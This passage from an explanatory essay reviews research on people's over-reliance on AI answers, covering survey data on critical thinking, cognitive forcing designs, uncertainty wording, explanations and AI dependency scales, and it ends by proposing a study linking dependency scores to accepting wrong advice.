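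They were less likely to report critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI's ability to do the task. The coefficient was −0.69 for each point on a five-point scale. It comes from a logistic regression, which predicts the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, so each point multiplied the odds of critical thinking by:

e^(−0.69) ≈ 0.50

A worker with a 59% chance of thinking critically about a task would have about a 42% chance if she were one point more confident in the AI. Each additional point of confidence in one's own ability to do the task raised the odds of thinking critically by about 30%.

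Workers also rated how much effort critical thinking took with AI compared with without it. They said evaluating the quality of work took less effort with AI in 55% of the tasks for which they rated it, and more in 16%. Those with more confidence in the AI tended to report less effort. They may have been checking less, but the AI may also have given them less to correct.

The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, because Lee and colleagues didn't examine the AI's answers or observe anyone checking them. The reasons workers gave for not thinking critically are more informative. Eighty-three mentioned trust in or reliance on the AI, 58 had trouble judging its answers, often because they didn't know the subject well enough, and 44 lacked time. Training in critical thinking would do little for one sales representative with a daily quota, who said that he or she didn't "have much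 room to ponder over the result".

### Getting people to check

Cognitive forcing designs make people think before they can accept an AI's answer, for instance by making them wait for it or commit to their own answer first. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing and second opinions among the measures that have improved people's reliance on AI, but report that displaying the AI's uncertainty had no effect. However, 20 of the 22 studies in their review tested laypeople, so the measures may work differently for professionals.

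Uncertainty expressed in words may work better. *Is That Clear?*, a 2026 study of clarifying questions, cites research in which people relied less on a language model's answers when it expressed uncertainty in the first person, as in "I'm not sure, but". But relying less on the model helps people only if the additional answers they reject are mostly wrong. A chatbot that hedged every answer would not help Dana decide which ones to check.

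Explanations seem to barely help people catch errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive, and someone who can't judge the answer may not be able to judge the explanation either.

*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) reports that people with enough time did better if they began without the model, while people under time pressure did better if they used it from the start.

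In the earlier example, Dana was right 90% of the time if she simply followed the model, and 97% if she made her own prediction first and looked into every disagreement. If each prediction took ten minutes, 100 of them would take nearly 17 hours and prevent seven mistakes. That is about two hours and 20 minutes per mistake prevented, not counting the phone calls. The time is well spent if a mistake means months of unpaid rent.

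People may also dislike being made to check. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A company that adds such a step to its chatbot risks losing users to a chatbot that answers immediately. An employer can more easily require the step, and can limit it to decisions where mistakes are serious.

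### Whether dependent people accept more wrong answers

There is little direct evidence on whether people with high dependency scores accept more wrong answers. The questionnaires that Raees and Papangelis found most often alongside behavioural measures cover topics such as confidence, trust and mental demand, not dependency. Research on dependency often measures over-reliance by asking people about it. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), for example, asked software engineers whether they would use a model's code without human review, but engineers can't report how many errors they have failed to notice.

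In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said in a questionnaire that they relied more on an AI system also followed its advice more often. The correlation was 0.425, so self-reported reliance accounts for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. But the questionnaire measured reliance, not unease without the model, and following advice more often isn't a mistake if the advice is good.

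*Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of questionnaires, reports that higher scores on the Generative AI Dependency Scale were associated with lower task performance and less critical thinking. This could be because dependent people accept more errors, or because people who struggle with a task come to depend on AI.

Trust in AI may link dependency to accepting wrong answers. Across Shaw and Nave's experiments, the odds of adopting a wrong answer, rather than overriding it and solving the puzzle, were about 4.4 times as high for people one standard deviation more trusting of AI. Trust was also the strongest predictor of instrumental dependency in the UK survey behind the LLM-D12. People with a high need for cognition, meaning they enjoy mental effort, were better at resisting the chatbot's wrong answers, but in the UK survey they were hardly less dependent than others. Dependency and failure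 to check may therefore have partly different causes.

Low confidence may also link dependency to accepting what the model says. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) found that people who were less sure of their first judgement were more likely to reverse it when a model argued against it. Their general views of AI mattered less. The LLM-D12 counts low confidence without the model as part of dependency, so people with high scores may also change their minds more easily. But people who doubt their own judgement might instead check the model's answers more carefully.

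Researchers could test this by having people complete the LLM-D12 and then, some days later, make a series of decisions with a model that is sometimes wrong, recording their own answer each time before seeing the model's advice. They would need at least 194 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2, and more if each person saw only a few wrong answers. They should also calculate both of Schemmer and colleagues' rates. If dependent people adopted more of both the wrong and the right advice, they would be following the model more often, which could make them more accurate if the model was good. If they adopted more of the wrong advice but no more of the right, they would be worse at telling the two apart.
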